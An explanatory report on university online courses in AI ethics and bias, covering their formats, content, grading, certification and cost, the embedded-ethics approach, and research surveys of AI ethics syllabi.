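# University online courses on AI ethics and bias: what they teach, how they are built and whether they change practice

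## Kinds of AI ethics course and where they came from

University online courses on artificial intelligence (AI) ethics teach people to recognise and deal with the moral problems AI raises. For instance, a system may treat some groups worse than others or do damage that nobody can trace to a responsible party. Some courses are free and open to everyone, some count toward a degree, and some are short paid courses for managers. Students take them, as do civil servants, engineers and others who encounter AI at work.

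A *practitioner* is someone whose job includes building, buying, deploying or overseeing AI systems. The word covers the engineers who write the software, but it also covers a project manager in a city's health department who has to advise on whether to buy software that estimates which residents are likely to develop heart disease. She does not write code and would like a course she can take in a few free evenings.

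The easiest kind of course to find is a MOOC, a massive open online course, which anyone can join and which is usually free to study, with a fee for the certificate. MOOCs began around 2012, when a few Stanford professors put their courses online for free, according to *The 100 Most Popular Online Courses (2025 Edition)* (2025) by Class Central, a search engine for online courses. The University of Helsinki's *Ethics of AI* is a MOOC with seven chapters that learners work through at their own pace. The University of Glasgow's *AI Ethics, Inclusion & Society* is a three-week introductory MOOC that learners can start at any time.

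A credit-bearing online course gives academic credit toward a qualification. The University of Colorado Boulder has one on algorithmic bias and professional ethics, which students can count toward a master's degree in computer science, according to GenAI Works' *Ethical issues of artificial intelligence and professional ethics*. An executive short course is a brief paid course for people in work, and it usually ends in a certificate without credit. Virginia Commonwealth University lists business leaders and managers first among the intended audience for *Ethics of AI*, its short course on AI in the workplace. Participants discuss which decisions to entrust to an AI system and who is responsible when the system causes harm.

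These types overlap. Helsinki's course is an open MOOC that also carries two credits, and Colorado Boulder teaches its degree course on Coursera, a commercial platform best known for MOOCs. From a course's type, the project manager can learn what she will have at the end and roughly what it will cost her, but very little about the content. The intended audience is a better guide to content, and some audiences are narrow. Digital Watch's *UNESCO and Oxford University launch global AI course for courts* describes a free course for judges and other court staff, made by the University of Oxford and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

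### What a model is, and when a prediction becomes a decision

The heart-disease software resembles a case that the City of Helsinki contributed to the university's course. Pasi Rautio, a project manager for the city, explained it in *The Ethics of AI online course urges us to consider what technology should be used for* (2020), an announcement from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). If an algorithm could use health data to identify residents with a raised risk of cardiovascular disease, the city could invite them for check-ups, improve their lives and save money. Rautio asked whether that would be ethical. This example covers nearly all the technical vocabulary a newcomer needs. The figures below are only illustrations.

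Such software relies on a *model*, a formula that turns facts about a case into an output, often using many adjustable numbers. Here the facts might be age, blood pressure and past prescriptions, and the output a score between 0 and 1. Engineers use a program to set the adjustable numbers from *training data*, which are past records such as the health files of 50,000 residents as they stood ten years ago. Each file comes with a *label*, the recorded answer that the model should learn to reproduce, which in this case is whether a doctor diagnosed heart disease during the following ten years. The program repeatedly adjusts the numbers to bring the scores closer to the labels. The trained model can then score a resident whose future is unknown, and that score is a *prediction*.

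The label is worth checking because it comes from a record that may have gaps. A resident who never visits a doctor gets the label "no diagnosis" even if she has heart disease.

A prediction becomes a *decision* when the city acts on it. Suppose the model gives one resident a score of 0.18. The city still needs a rule, such as "invite everybody who scores 0.15 or more", and an official has to choose the cut-off. If it is 0.10, the clinics may be overrun. If it is 0.30, fewer healthy people receive an alarming letter, but more people who will fall ill receive none. The model does not determine which of those outcomes is worse. An insurer could also use the same 0.18 to raise the resident's premium. A course that covers only the accuracy of the score therefore leaves out much of what the project manager has to judge.

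Chatbots also run on models. They are trained mostly on text, the label is in effect the next word, and the output is more text. The decision is harder to spot because it may consist of a clerk pasting the chatbot's answer into someone's file.

### From ethical theories to a list of principles

Early advice on teaching AI ethics started from moral philosophy rather than from the kind of influential list of principles that has shaped many syllabi. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) called on university instructors to teach ethics to AI students and explained how to do so, either as a unit within a general AI course (now often known as embedded ethics) or as a standalone course on ethics. They based the teaching on three schools of thought. Deontology judges an act by duties and rules, utilitarianism by the total good and harm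 that follow from it, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses and forms. Two of their case studies borrowed from films, including one about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* series.

Burton and colleagues taught several ethical theories because, they argued, most American students arrive as utilitarians without knowing it and apply the theory badly, counting too few of the people a decision affects. They wanted students to be able to describe a situation in ethical terms as well as judge it. That demanding aim suits a semester-long course taught in person better than a short online one.

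Two years later, a group in Montreal started from a concrete problem instead. IVADO, a data science institute, and Mila, an AI research institute, held a summer school on bias and discrimination in AI from 3 to 6 June 2019. According to the programme (IVADO, 2019), it would focus on gender, race and socioeconomic bias and on "data-driven predictive models leading to decisions", which is the step from score to letter in the heart-disease example. Researchers and practitioners were taught where bias comes from, how computer scientists define fairness and how to train a model under fairness constraints. They also had a tutorial on Aequitas, a software toolkit for checking models for bias, and a workshop on the Canadian government's procedure for assessing its own algorithms. One speaker on the last day was a New York legal aid lawyer who had challenged the state's bail system in court. The organisers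 turned the school into a MOOC, *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, on edX. They probably released it in March 2020, though the announcement, Mila's *Introducing two new online courses to hone your digital intelligence knowledge and skills*, is undated.

The list of principles came instead from the ethical guidelines for AI that companies, ministries and professional bodies had been publishing at a growing rate. In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined whether these guidelines agreed. They collected 84 documents, 88% of which dated from after 2016, and sorted the values they found under eleven headings.

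| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, non-bias, non-discrimination, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | safety, security, harm, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence | 41 | well-being, common good |
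| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the five most common each appear in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues described as an emerging convergence. Beneficence, the duty to do good, appears in just under half.

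The counts can make the guidelines seem to agree more than they do. Each count is the number of documents that mention a value, and the categories are broad enough to group "redress" with "diversity". When Jobin and colleagues read the passages closely, they found large differences in the meaning of each principle, the reasons given for it and the actions recommended. The sample is also uneven. Private companies issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18, the United States and the United Kingdom together account for more than a third, and African and South American countries are represented only through international bodies. A later review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) also found growing agreement on the same five principles but sharp disagreement over what to do in practice. The principles are therefore useful chapter headings, but learners who know only the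 headings won't yet know what to recommend to a city council.

### Helsinki, 2020, and Seoul, 2026

The University of Helsinki used the five principles as chapter headings. Its opening chapter, *A framework for AI ethics*, cites Jobin and colleagues' review for the claim that AI ethics has converged on these principles. Five of the seven chapters then cover one principle each. The heart-disease software example introduces all five.

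- *Non-maleficence* is the duty not to cause harm, such as the fright of a false alarm or the false comfort of hearing nothing.
- *Accountability* means that an identifiable party, whether the city, the supplier or a doctor, has to explain the system's effects and bear the consequences.
- *Transparency* means making available what others need in order to understand and check the system. The City of Helsinki keeps a public register of the services in which it uses AI.
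- *Human rights* are the basic entitlements of every person, among them privacy, which a search through everyone's health files puts at risk.
- *Fairness* concerns whether the invitations, or the model's mistakes, fall unjustifiably on some groups more than on others.

Unlike the review's list of eleven principles, this one leaves out privacy as a heading and includes human rights. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) gives some support for adding human rights. It sorted statements of principle from 29 countries under 33 narrower keywords, and human rights was among the most widely shared. Which principles appear to be agreed on worldwide depends partly on how finely a researcher divides the categories. The University of Cambridge has built a course on autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice, the four principles familiar from medical ethics,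 and treats transparency, privacy and accountability as more specific versions of them.

The University of Helsinki launched *Ethics of AI* on 27 November 2020, with the cities of Helsinki, Amsterdam and London and Finland's Ministry of Finance as partners. The partners supplied real cases, which partly explains why the course says so much about public services. Anna-Mari Rusanen, the philosopher in charge of the content, worked for both the university and the ministry, and students and officials were asking her the same questions. In FCAI's announcement, she complained that organisations had written plenty of AI ethics guidelines but often only partly put them into practice. She also rejected the idea that a better algorithm could solve deep-rooted social problems.

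Nearly six years later UNESCO gave a similar reason for its own course, which it built with LG AI Research, part of the South Korean LG group. At the launch ceremony in Seoul on 20 July 2026, UNESCO's director-general said that principles alone were not enough to build ethical AI, according to LG AI Research's *LG and UNESCO Globally Launch the Global MOOC on Ethics of AI Project*. MLex's *South Korea's LG AI Research, Unesco launch open global AI-ethics learning project* (2026) confirms the date. The course is free on Coursera. Academics from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Oxford Internet Institute are among those who developed and teach it, but it is not a university course.

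The ten modules in the outline of UNESCO's *Global MOOC on the Ethics of AI* follow the agency's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021. Their emphasis differs from that of the earlier Helsinki course. Fairness has a module, and transparency and accountability share one. Environmental sustainability, which only 14 of the 84 guidelines mentioned, now has its own module. No module is titled non-maleficence, but testing and risk assessment cover much of the same material. Both Rusanen and UNESCO's director-general presented their courses as a way to put principles into practice, but a syllabus can't establish whether learners do so at work.

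### How many courses there are

Class Central's *AI Ethics Courses and Certifications*, a page of the search engine's catalogue, lists 582 courses under the label "AI Ethics". The number of full university courses on the subject must be well below that, because the list includes YouTube conference talks of 15 to 18 minutes as well as a ten-week course on edX. The count also depends on the label. There are 322 entries under "Responsible AI" and 132 under "Ethics in AI", as Class Central's *Ethics in AI Courses and Certifications* shows, and the lists may overlap, so their totals should not be added together. The project manager would do better to check a course's length and institution than to rely on its label.

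Tidjon and Khomh found far fewer courses when they counted practical measures for carrying out AI principles. Among 121 measures drawn from documents from 2016 to 2022, they found 28 pieces of software, 26 sets of guidelines and only 10 training courses, and they named the lack of practical training as one of the gaps between principle and practice. Their sample came from the reports and websites of officially recognised institutions, so it was not a full count of courses. Practical training could still be scarce even though a catalogue lists hundreds of entries, if most of those entries are short talks and introductions.

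Audiences for AI ethics courses are modest by the standards of online education. Helsinki's course had more than 2,000 active students in 2021, and more than 60,000 people had browsed the material, according to the University of Helsinki's *Understanding the ethics of artificial intelligence is becoming a civic skill*. The UNESCO course had 13,516 learners on Coursera about five weeks after its launch. By comparison, Google's *AI Essentials*, a general introduction to AI also on Coursera, drew more than 900,000 enrolments and was the most popular new online course of 2024.

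## How the courses are built, graded and certified

The project manager in the heart-disease example has a few free evenings, so some courses will be too long for her. The shortest is Mila's *Unpacking Bias*, a live session of two and a half hours with an hour of preparation. UNESCO estimates that its MOOC takes ten hours. The London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) offers a paid course for professionals, *Ethics of AI*, which has the same title as Helsinki's and takes 18 to 24 hours over three weeks. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Ethical Issues in AI and Professional Ethics* takes about 40 hours. Georgia Tech's *CS6603 AI, Ethics, and Society* (2025), an online master's course, fills an eleven-week summer term.

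The University of Helsinki's *How to study* doesn't state the number of hours, but the course carries two credits in the European Credit Transfer and Accumulation System (ECTS), nominally 50 to 60 hours of work at 25 to 30 hours per credit. The Montreal course has seven and a half hours of video, according to Class Central's *Bias and Discrimination in AI*. edX's *Free online courses from Université de Montréal* still listed the course in August 2026. The best available figure for the price of its certificate is in a 2024 entry for *Bias and Discrimination in AI* in Findcourses, a commercial directory.

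| Course and date of the facts | Intended for | Time | Work and grading | Credential | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Helsinki, *Ethics of AI* (undated) | Anyone; no coding | Own pace; 50–60 hours on paper | Multiple-choice, numerical and written exercises; software and other learners grade most | Certificate; 2 ECTS credits on enrolment | Free; credits may carry a fee |
| Montreal, *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2024 and August 2026) | Professionals and academics with basic maths and programming | 7.5 hours of video; 4–6 hours a week | Quiz after each segment | Verified certificate | Free; certificate $149 in 2024 |
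| Georgia Tech, CS 6603 (summer 2025) | Master's students with basic programming | 11 weeks | Coding projects, critiques, discussions, two exams | Letter grade | Master's tuition |
| University of Colorado Boulder, on Coursera (2026) | Beginners | 4 weeks at 10 hours | Five assignments, four peer reviews | Certificate; can count toward a degree after admission | In the Coursera Plus subscription |
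| LSE, *Ethics of AI* (November 2026) | People who use, manage, evaluate or advise on AI; no prerequisites | 3 weeks at 6–8 hours | Live sessions, forums, quizzes, final project | Certificate and digital badge | £650 |
| Mila, *Unpacking Bias* (January 2026) | Engineers, researchers, product developers, marketing staff; basic probability, linear algebra and machine learning | 3.5 hours | Live session; no graded work listed | None listed | $250 plus tax |
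| UNESCO, *Global MOOC on the Ethics of AI* (July 2026) | Intermediate learners | 10 hours | Two assignments, with AI grading | Certificate | In the Coursera Plus subscription |

Longer courses don't necessarily cost more. Helsinki offers 50 to 60 hours of study for free, while Mila charges $250 for three and a half hours. Learners on the paid courses are mostly paying for staff time. At LSE the fee covers weekly live sessions, a head tutor for questions about the content and an adviser for everything else. *AI and Society*, an eight-week certificate course from the University of British Columbia (UBC), costs $1,950 for about 55 hours and also includes live classes. Free courses can't afford that many staff, so software and learners do most of the marking.

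### Reading and writing in Helsinki

Learners on the Helsinki course sign in, read a section of text and then do its assignments, and the site tracks their progress. They may take the sections in any order, although the university recommends its own. The chapters pair each principle with a question. Charles University in Prague, which gives its students credit for the course, lists the question for accountability as who should be blamed, and the question for transparency as whether we should know how AI works.

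None of the exercises involves programming. Software checks the multiple-choice and numerical ones. Other learners, and sometimes instructors, grade the written answers. Learners also develop their own examples of AI in use and review each other's, according to Jamk, a Finnish university of applied sciences that accepts the certificate toward its own studies.

To pass, a learner has to do 90% of the assignments, have 80% of all assignments accepted, and complete the final assignment and a feedback form. Charles University and Jamk both give the second threshold as 50%, but Helsinki issues the certificate, so its 80% is the figure to plan for. Everyone who passes has to fill in the feedback form, but learners who drop out early never reach it, so the feedback is probably biased in the course's favour.

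Anyone who passes can download the certificate. To receive the two credits, students must also enrol at the university's Open University. The University of Helsinki's *Open online courses or MOOCs* warns that registering credits can cost money even when the studying was free.

Peer grading lets courses set written work for thousands of people who pay nothing, but it also makes their marks depend on each other's fairness. One anonymous reviewer on Class Central recommended the course but complained of bad marks from malicious peers, one of whom commented "hehehe". The same reviewer said most peers graded fairly, and the 80% rule allows for a few unfair marks.

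The University of Colorado Boulder also relies on peer review in its degree courses. In *Current Issues in Ethics and AI*, a sister course to the one in the table, four peer reviews make up 40% of the grade and a peer-reviewed final project another 35%. Five of the project's six questions have already appeared in quizzes. Students may reuse their earlier answers but are asked to revise and expand them.

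### Code and personal data at Georgia Tech

Students in Georgia Tech's course use data from their own social media account, or from a friend or relative, for the first assignment. They do it in the same week as lessons on data collection and the difference between ethics and law. The course then covers statistics, including how a skewed sample misleads and why correlation doesn't establish a cause. Students take a midterm exam on both subjects in week 5.

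The course then covers three technologies, explaining how each one works before discussing its bias. It starts with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, and moves on to facial recognition and then predictive algorithms, with a lesson on their use against crime. In week 8 the students try AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool, two free tools for examining how a model treats different groups of people, and write a critique of the What-If Tool. After lessons on reducing bias, they do a last homework project and then a final project. By the end they should be able to turn a biased dataset into what the syllabus calls "a more objective solution".

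Homework projects count for 40% of the grade, the final project for 15%, and discussions and exercises together for 15%. The written critiques count for 10%, and each of the two exams counts for another 10%. Students may hold any opinion, as long as they can support it and discuss the trade-offs.

Finishing with a repaired dataset might wrongly teach students that ethical problems are technical faults that can be fixed. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found that students with ethics training scored higher on critical agency, roughly the sense that they can question technology and act on its harms, but also higher on "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology will solve social problems. This is some evidence for the worry, but it is only a correlation and doesn't distinguish one kind of course from another. CS 6603 also has case studies that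 code can't settle, including one on a refused loan and one on manipulation by Facebook, in which each student has to reply to at least two classmates.

### Fitting a course to people with jobs

The most common adaptation is a case from working life. Participants at LSE judge who is accountable when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong and look for manipulation in a companion chatbot. The older outline in LSE's *Ethics of AI Masterclass* focused more on the workplace, with bias in hiring and the surveillance of staff, while the November 2026 version has a whole module on individuals' responsibilities when they use AI themselves. Helsinki's city partners supplied cases that suit project managers better than those in either LSE version.

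The second adaptation is self-pacing, which lets learners start at any time but also makes it easy to stop. As a compromise, LSE combines self-paced study with one live session a week. Mila scheduled its whole session for a Wednesday from 12:30 to 3:00 p.m., when many learners would need time away from work to attend.

Courses differ most over what the learner should take back to work. The Montreal MOOC teaches the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and UNESCO has a module built around Stanford's AI Ethics Toolkit. LSE participants write and keep a final project on a hypothetical AI scenario, but LSE says it doesn't aim to give them a checklist. A ready-made procedure is probably more useful than practice in reasoning to someone who has to advise on a purchase next month. But it will fail when the software raises a problem that the procedure's designers didn't foresee, and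 practice in reasoning would help then.

Separate tracks for engineers and managers are hard to find. LSE recommends the same three-week course to board members and data scientists. Mila lists both marketing staff and machine learning engineers as its audience and expects all of them to know basic linear algebra. One exception is *AI in Society*, a MOOC from Una Europa, an alliance of European universities. The University of Zurich (UZH) tells its students that the MOOC will suggest elective modules to suit their background. Teaching engineers and managers together has some merit, because the engineer who trains a model and the manager who chooses its cut-off will have to understand each other, but the manager shouldn't need linear algebra for that.

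### What a quiz or an AI grader misses

The UNESCO course consists of 37 videos, 20 readings and two assignments, one in the fifth module and one in the tenth. AI does at least some of the grading, which keeps the course cheap to run however many people enroll. Learners also don't have to wait for another person to read their work.

Multiple-choice questions don't test whether learners can spot an ethical problem, because the problem is already stated in the question. A learner might get the mark for choosing "non-maleficence" as the principle that a false alarm about heart disease violates. At work, learners have to notice the problem themselves, perhaps by reading a supplier's sales brochure and realizing that "no diagnosis" includes people who never see a doctor. A lucky guess also gets the same mark as a well-reasoned answer.

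An AI grader can read a written answer, so it could assess a learner's reasons, but it doesn't give her a colleague who disagrees. Sensible people will differ over whether the city should send letters to everyone who scores above 0.10 or only to those above 0.15, and a learner finds out how strong her case is when she has to answer someone who would choose differently. A grader that follows a fixed marking scheme may reward her for using the expected vocabulary. Although UNESCO's module covers transparency and accountability, the course page identifies the privacy notice that governs her data but doesn't explain how the AI arrives at a grade.

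Learners can also use a chatbot to write a passable answer to most short exercises on accountability, and a peer grader may not notice. Georgia Tech allows students to discuss ideas with AI, as they would with a classmate, but forbids them to copy anything from it into their work. Students take the closed-book midterm at home in front of a webcam, after showing their ID and scanning the room, but it counts for only 10% of the grade.

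A certificate from an open course is therefore reasonable evidence that someone put in the time, but a rather weak sign of whether they can reason about a new case. An employer who wants to test that ability should ask to see the final project and spend ten minutes questioning the candidate about it.

### Who finishes, and who has to train

Most people who join a MOOC don't earn a certificate. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) found that about 3% of participants in Harvard's and MIT's edX courses finished in 2017–18, compared with 46% of those who had signed up for the paid, verified track. These figures are old and cover all subjects. The closest figure for AI ethics is Helsinki's 2021 count of one active student for roughly every thirty people who had browsed the material. This isn't a completion rate, because people can browse without joining and active students may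 still drop out.

Even when few people finish a course, the others may still learn something useful. The project manager might read the chapters on accountability and fairness, find what she needs for her report to the city and leave. But she would have nothing to show an employer who wanted proof of training.

European employers have had a legal reason to train their staff in AI since 2 February 2025, when Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act took effect. In its original wording, the article requires organisations that supply AI systems or use them professionally to do their best to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy. What counts as sufficient depends on what staff already know and where they use the system, so a nurse and a programmer may need different training. The article doesn't prescribe a course, and the European Commission has advised that organisations can keep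 an internal record of training instead of obtaining certificates.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to soften the duty through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, governments and the Commission would encourage AI literacy, and companies would no longer have to ensure it. An employer should therefore check the amended text before buying a course to comply with Article 4. With or without the change, the law gives employers more reason to buy general training on a system's uses and risks than a philosophy course. LSE seems to recognise this, since it markets its course to compliance staff who want to justify decisions "beyond regulatory requirements", and its first module explains how AI ethics differs from compliance.

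### One course, or a little ethics in every course

All seven courses in the table are standalone courses. Inside computer science degrees, that design has plenty of critics.

Even standalone courses are far from universal there. *Do I Have to Take This Class?* reviewed 250 bachelor's programmes around the world and found that almost half offered no course on computing ethics, while 33% required one. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites another count, which included ethics taught within technical courses and found that 55% of programmes required some. The students who most need an ethics course may well skip it if it is optional, as CS 6603 is in Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science.

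Compulsory courses can also disappoint. The University of Michigan long taught most of its undergraduate computing ethics in "Professionalism", a two-credit course for final-year students dating from around 2000. The department has since decided that the course is outmoded and comes too late, according to *Teaching Empathy, Leadership, and Ethics in Computing* (2026), and it piloted a new one in 2025–26. For *Learning about ethics and equity in engineering*, researchers interviewed 13 early-career engineers, many of whom felt unprepared for the ethical side of the job, though 13 engineers can't represent computing graduates as a whole.

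The best-known alternative comes from Harvard. In *Embedded EthiCS*, Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) report that even students who cared about ethics kept losing sight of it in the researchers' own classes once they had a technical problem to solve. If that is how people forget, a separate course won't help much, because it teaches ethics when students aren't coding. Harvard therefore put short ethics modules inside ordinary computer science courses, so that students would repeatedly practise ethical reasoning alongside technical work. Grosz and colleagues expected the effect to compound across modules and didn't expect any single one to produce an ethical designer.

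To plan a Harvard module, a philosopher, either an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher, and the computer scientist in charge of the course pick a topic from the syllabus that raises an ethical problem. The philosopher prepares and leads one or two class sessions on it and designs an assignment. In the machine learning course, the case was an employer whose hiring practices had a sound business rationale but produced results that tracked applicants' race. Students considered whether this was discrimination under anti-classification theories, which object to sorting people by a trait such as race, and under anti-subordination theories, which object to practices that keep a disadvantaged group down. For homework, they designed a fairer hiring algorithm and defended their choices.

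The pilot reached 14 courses in three semesters, with first one and then two philosophy doctoral students building the modules. In every course, more than 80% of the students surveyed found the sessions interesting, though this doesn't measure what they learned. The pilot showed that the arrangement could work without much extra effort from the computer scientists. The organisers also learned that students take a module seriously when the assignment counts toward the grade and the regular lecturer attends.

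One or two sessions a semester is not much. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), which studied similar modules at Northeastern University, attributes the short format partly to a packed curriculum with little room for full ethics courses. Harvard hoped that the benefits of repeated modules would compound, but a 2023 comparison of one module with several, summarised in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), casts doubt on this. It found a robust benefit from the first module, but further modules in the same semester added nothing to students' confidence in handling ethical issues. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* looked at seven years of Embedded EthiCS and found the modules unevenly distributed across computer science, with little for the standard course on the theory of computation, so how much ethics students are taught can depend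 on which electives they choose.

Staffing is a harder problem, since few universities have as many philosophers as Harvard. Computer scientists usually teach the ethics, although a survey of more than 300 educators that Georgia Tech reported found a preference for teams from several disciplines. Many teachers are willing to cover ethics. In *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses* (2022), 64% of the computing teachers surveyed already included some in the course they answered questions about, though teachers who care about ethics were probably more likely to respond. *Who Teaches AI Ethics* (2026) surveyed 91 American instructors and found that they were strongly inclined to include AI ethics but faced persistent barriers. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) drew on discussions with 202 experts and called it essential to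 embed ethics throughout the AI curriculum. It also reported a shortage of staff who know AI at all and recommended training teachers in AI ethics.

A more important limit for online learners is that embedding requires a series of technical courses, and the project manager isn't taking any. Kate Vredenburgh, one of the philosophers who developed Harvard's programme, now convenes LSE's three-week standalone course. For people who have left university, the technical work that ethics should be taught alongside is their job, and the closest an online course can get to that is to let them bring a case from work.

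## What surveys of syllabi have found

Seven courses are too few to show what universities usually teach as AI ethics, so several research teams have collected syllabi and counted the topics they list. This takes little work because nobody has to sit in on a class. But a syllabus is only a plan, and a lecturer may skip a listed topic or add others. Syllabi also don't record what students learned. Reviews of teaching experiments are a better source on learning, though syllabi are more useful for finding out which topics lecturers thought worth listing and which departments do the teaching.

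### The first counts

Much of this research goes back to an online spreadsheet that Casey Fiesler, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, set up so that people who taught technology ethics could add their courses. Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020), in *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?*, studied 202 courses from departments that included computer science, information science, philosophy and law. They had syllabi for 115 and sorted the topics into 15 categories. The four most common were law and policy; privacy and surveillance; philosophy; and inequality, justice and human rights. AI and algorithms came fifth. Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency*, mention that ranking when explaining why they made their own course at the University of Amsterdam more technical.

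The same three researchers then looked at AI alone in *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020), which compared 31 standalone AI ethics courses at 22 American universities with 20 technical AI courses that included some ethics, at 12 universities. Two researchers read the material, agreed on categories and applied them to every course. The results for the standalone courses follow.

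| Topic | Share of 31 courses | Some of what it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 87% | discrimination, fairness, inequality |
| Automation and robots | 71% | jobs, autonomous weapons, self-driving cars |
| Law and policy | 55% | who should regulate AI, police use of AI |
| Philosophy and morality | 45% | human responsibility, dignity |
| Consequences of algorithms | 45% | filter bubbles, targeted advertising |
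| Privacy | 32% | unexpected sharing of personal data |
| Future of AI | 26% | superintelligence, the future of jobs |
| History of AI | 19% | early computing, ideas about intelligence |

The percentages are rough because a class on facial recognition, for example, could count as bias, privacy or law, depending on how the lecturer described it. Privacy probably came up in more than a third of the courses. Burton and colleagues had wanted to build the teaching around traditional ethical theories such as utilitarianism or deontology, but only two of the 31 syllabi mentioned them. Many lecturers assigned news stories instead, including one about how Facebook had suggested a mental health practitioner's patients to one another as friends.

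In the technical courses, the main ethics topics were bias, fairness and privacy, and Garrett and colleagues suspected that lecturers often treated them as mathematical concepts. Three courses taught differential privacy, a technique that limits what a trained model can reveal about the people in its data. Most of the courses left ethics to the last two classes, and one scheduled it only "if time allows". Even so, these courses covered more ethics than most. The team took many of them from an earlier survey of leading American computer science departments, which had found any mention of ethics in only 12% of technical courses.

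The sample was not representative. Lecturers had volunteered many of the syllabi, so it probably favours people who are active on social media and happy to share their material. The sample also overlaps with the sample of 202, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

### Build, Assess and Govern

For *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022) wanted a more international sample and a method that relied less on human judgement. They took 123 AI courses from Fiesler's spreadsheet and searched for more, especially in regions it covered poorly, which brought the total to 166 courses at 105 universities.

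The paper's abstract gives the wrong regional counts. It lists 116 courses from North America, 36 from Europe, 11 from Asia and 10 from elsewhere, a total of 173. The paper's breakdown by department has 33 from Europe and 6 from Oceania and South America, which brings the total to 166. The conclusion repeats these figures, so they are almost certainly correct.

The team used topic modelling, in which software looks for groups of words that tend to occur together. It treats each syllabus as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities, then searches for the lists that best account for the words in the syllabi. For example, "moral", "robot" and "philosophical" often appeared in the same syllabi, so the software put them in one topic. The software can't name topics, so two experts labelled each one after reading its 15 most probable words and looking at the syllabi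 where it was prominent. Five of the ten topics were about grading, plagiarism and other administration. The five about content were media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security and applications. Ethics wasn't a separate topic, probably because the word is too common in these syllabi to distinguish one from another.

Javed and colleagues also counted the verbs in the syllabi. Educators often rank learning aims with Bloom's taxonomy, which runs from remembering facts to creating something new, and each level has typical verbs, such as "list" and "define" for remembering. The researchers combined topics, verbs and departments to describe three ways of teaching AI ethics.

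| | Build | Assess | Govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who teaches it | Computer science | Several departments together | Humanities and law |
| Main topics | Responsible design, applications | Philosophy, applications | Media and society, data security |
| What students practise | Creating, applying | Evaluating, analysing | Understanding, remembering |

They worry that each profession learns only its own part. In the heart-disease example, an engineer from a Build course could design the risk score, and a lawyer from a Govern course would know the rules on health data, but neither would have had much practice deciding with the other whether the benefits of searching everyone's files justify the intrusion. They propose a general ethics module taught by instructors from several disciplines, followed by a module for each profession taught by a specialist.

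The data are less clear-cut than the three-way split suggests. Computer science courses spread their content fairly evenly across the five topics, with shares from 16% to 23%. Law courses look far more specialised, with 45% of their content on data security, but the sample contains only five of them. Humanities courses lean toward media and society, at 31%. The verbs in the syllabi are also weak evidence, since a course can list "create" as a goal and still teach through lectures. Javed and colleagues found many such mismatches. For instance, courses heavy on applications relied a good deal on lectures and group discussion.

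Another computer analysis gives some support to a looser division. In *Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis*, Hooper and Lunn (2024) used software to sort the topics of 45 syllabi into between two and ten groups, and found that two fitted best. One group was general and philosophical, and the other was technical or about specific ethical concepts.

### Three recent surveys

North American courses make up 70% of the sample in *Build, Assess and Govern*, so it is a poor guide to a country like India, which has more than two million computing undergraduates. In *AI Ethics Education in India*, Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) searched 3,395 computing syllabi from the country's 100 top-ranked engineering institutions and found AI ethics in any form in 75, or 2.21%. Of those 75, 60% gave it one session, 20% gave it two and 13% gave it a week. Only about five courses were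 entirely about AI ethics.

The 2.21% is a share of all the computing courses surveyed, many of which presumably have little to do with AI, so it isn't comparable with the 12% for technical AI courses in the United States. Privacy, law and data governance appeared in 42% of the Indian courses, accountability and policy in 32%, and bias and fairness in only 18%, whereas 87% of the American standalone courses covered bias. Much of that gap may come from the format, because a lecturer with one session can't cover every topic.

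*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) judges courses as well as describing them. It defines justice as giving people what they need to remove the barriers they face. Over ten weeks, a team of seven wrote a rubric of 20 criteria, each scored from 0 for "not evident" to 3 for "fully evident". Some criteria concern content, such as whether the learning outcomes connect clearly to algorithmic fairness. Others concern teaching, such as whether students do anything besides exams, quizzes and essays. The team applied the rubric to 24 syllabi from 16 American institutions. Eighteen of the syllabi were for graduate courses, and 16 came from computer science departments.

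GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap language model from OpenAI, did the scoring. The researchers told it to act as the course's instructor, then as the head of department, an evaluator from inside the university and one from outside. In each role, it scored every criterion and briefly justified each score.

Most syllabi did well on neutral language, variety in readings and assignments, and at least some mention of potential harms and ways to reduce bias. They did worse on stating clear goals. Justice and challenges to colonial ways of thinking were among the rarest themes. Graduate courses scored higher than undergraduate ones on nearly every criterion, though there were only six undergraduate courses.

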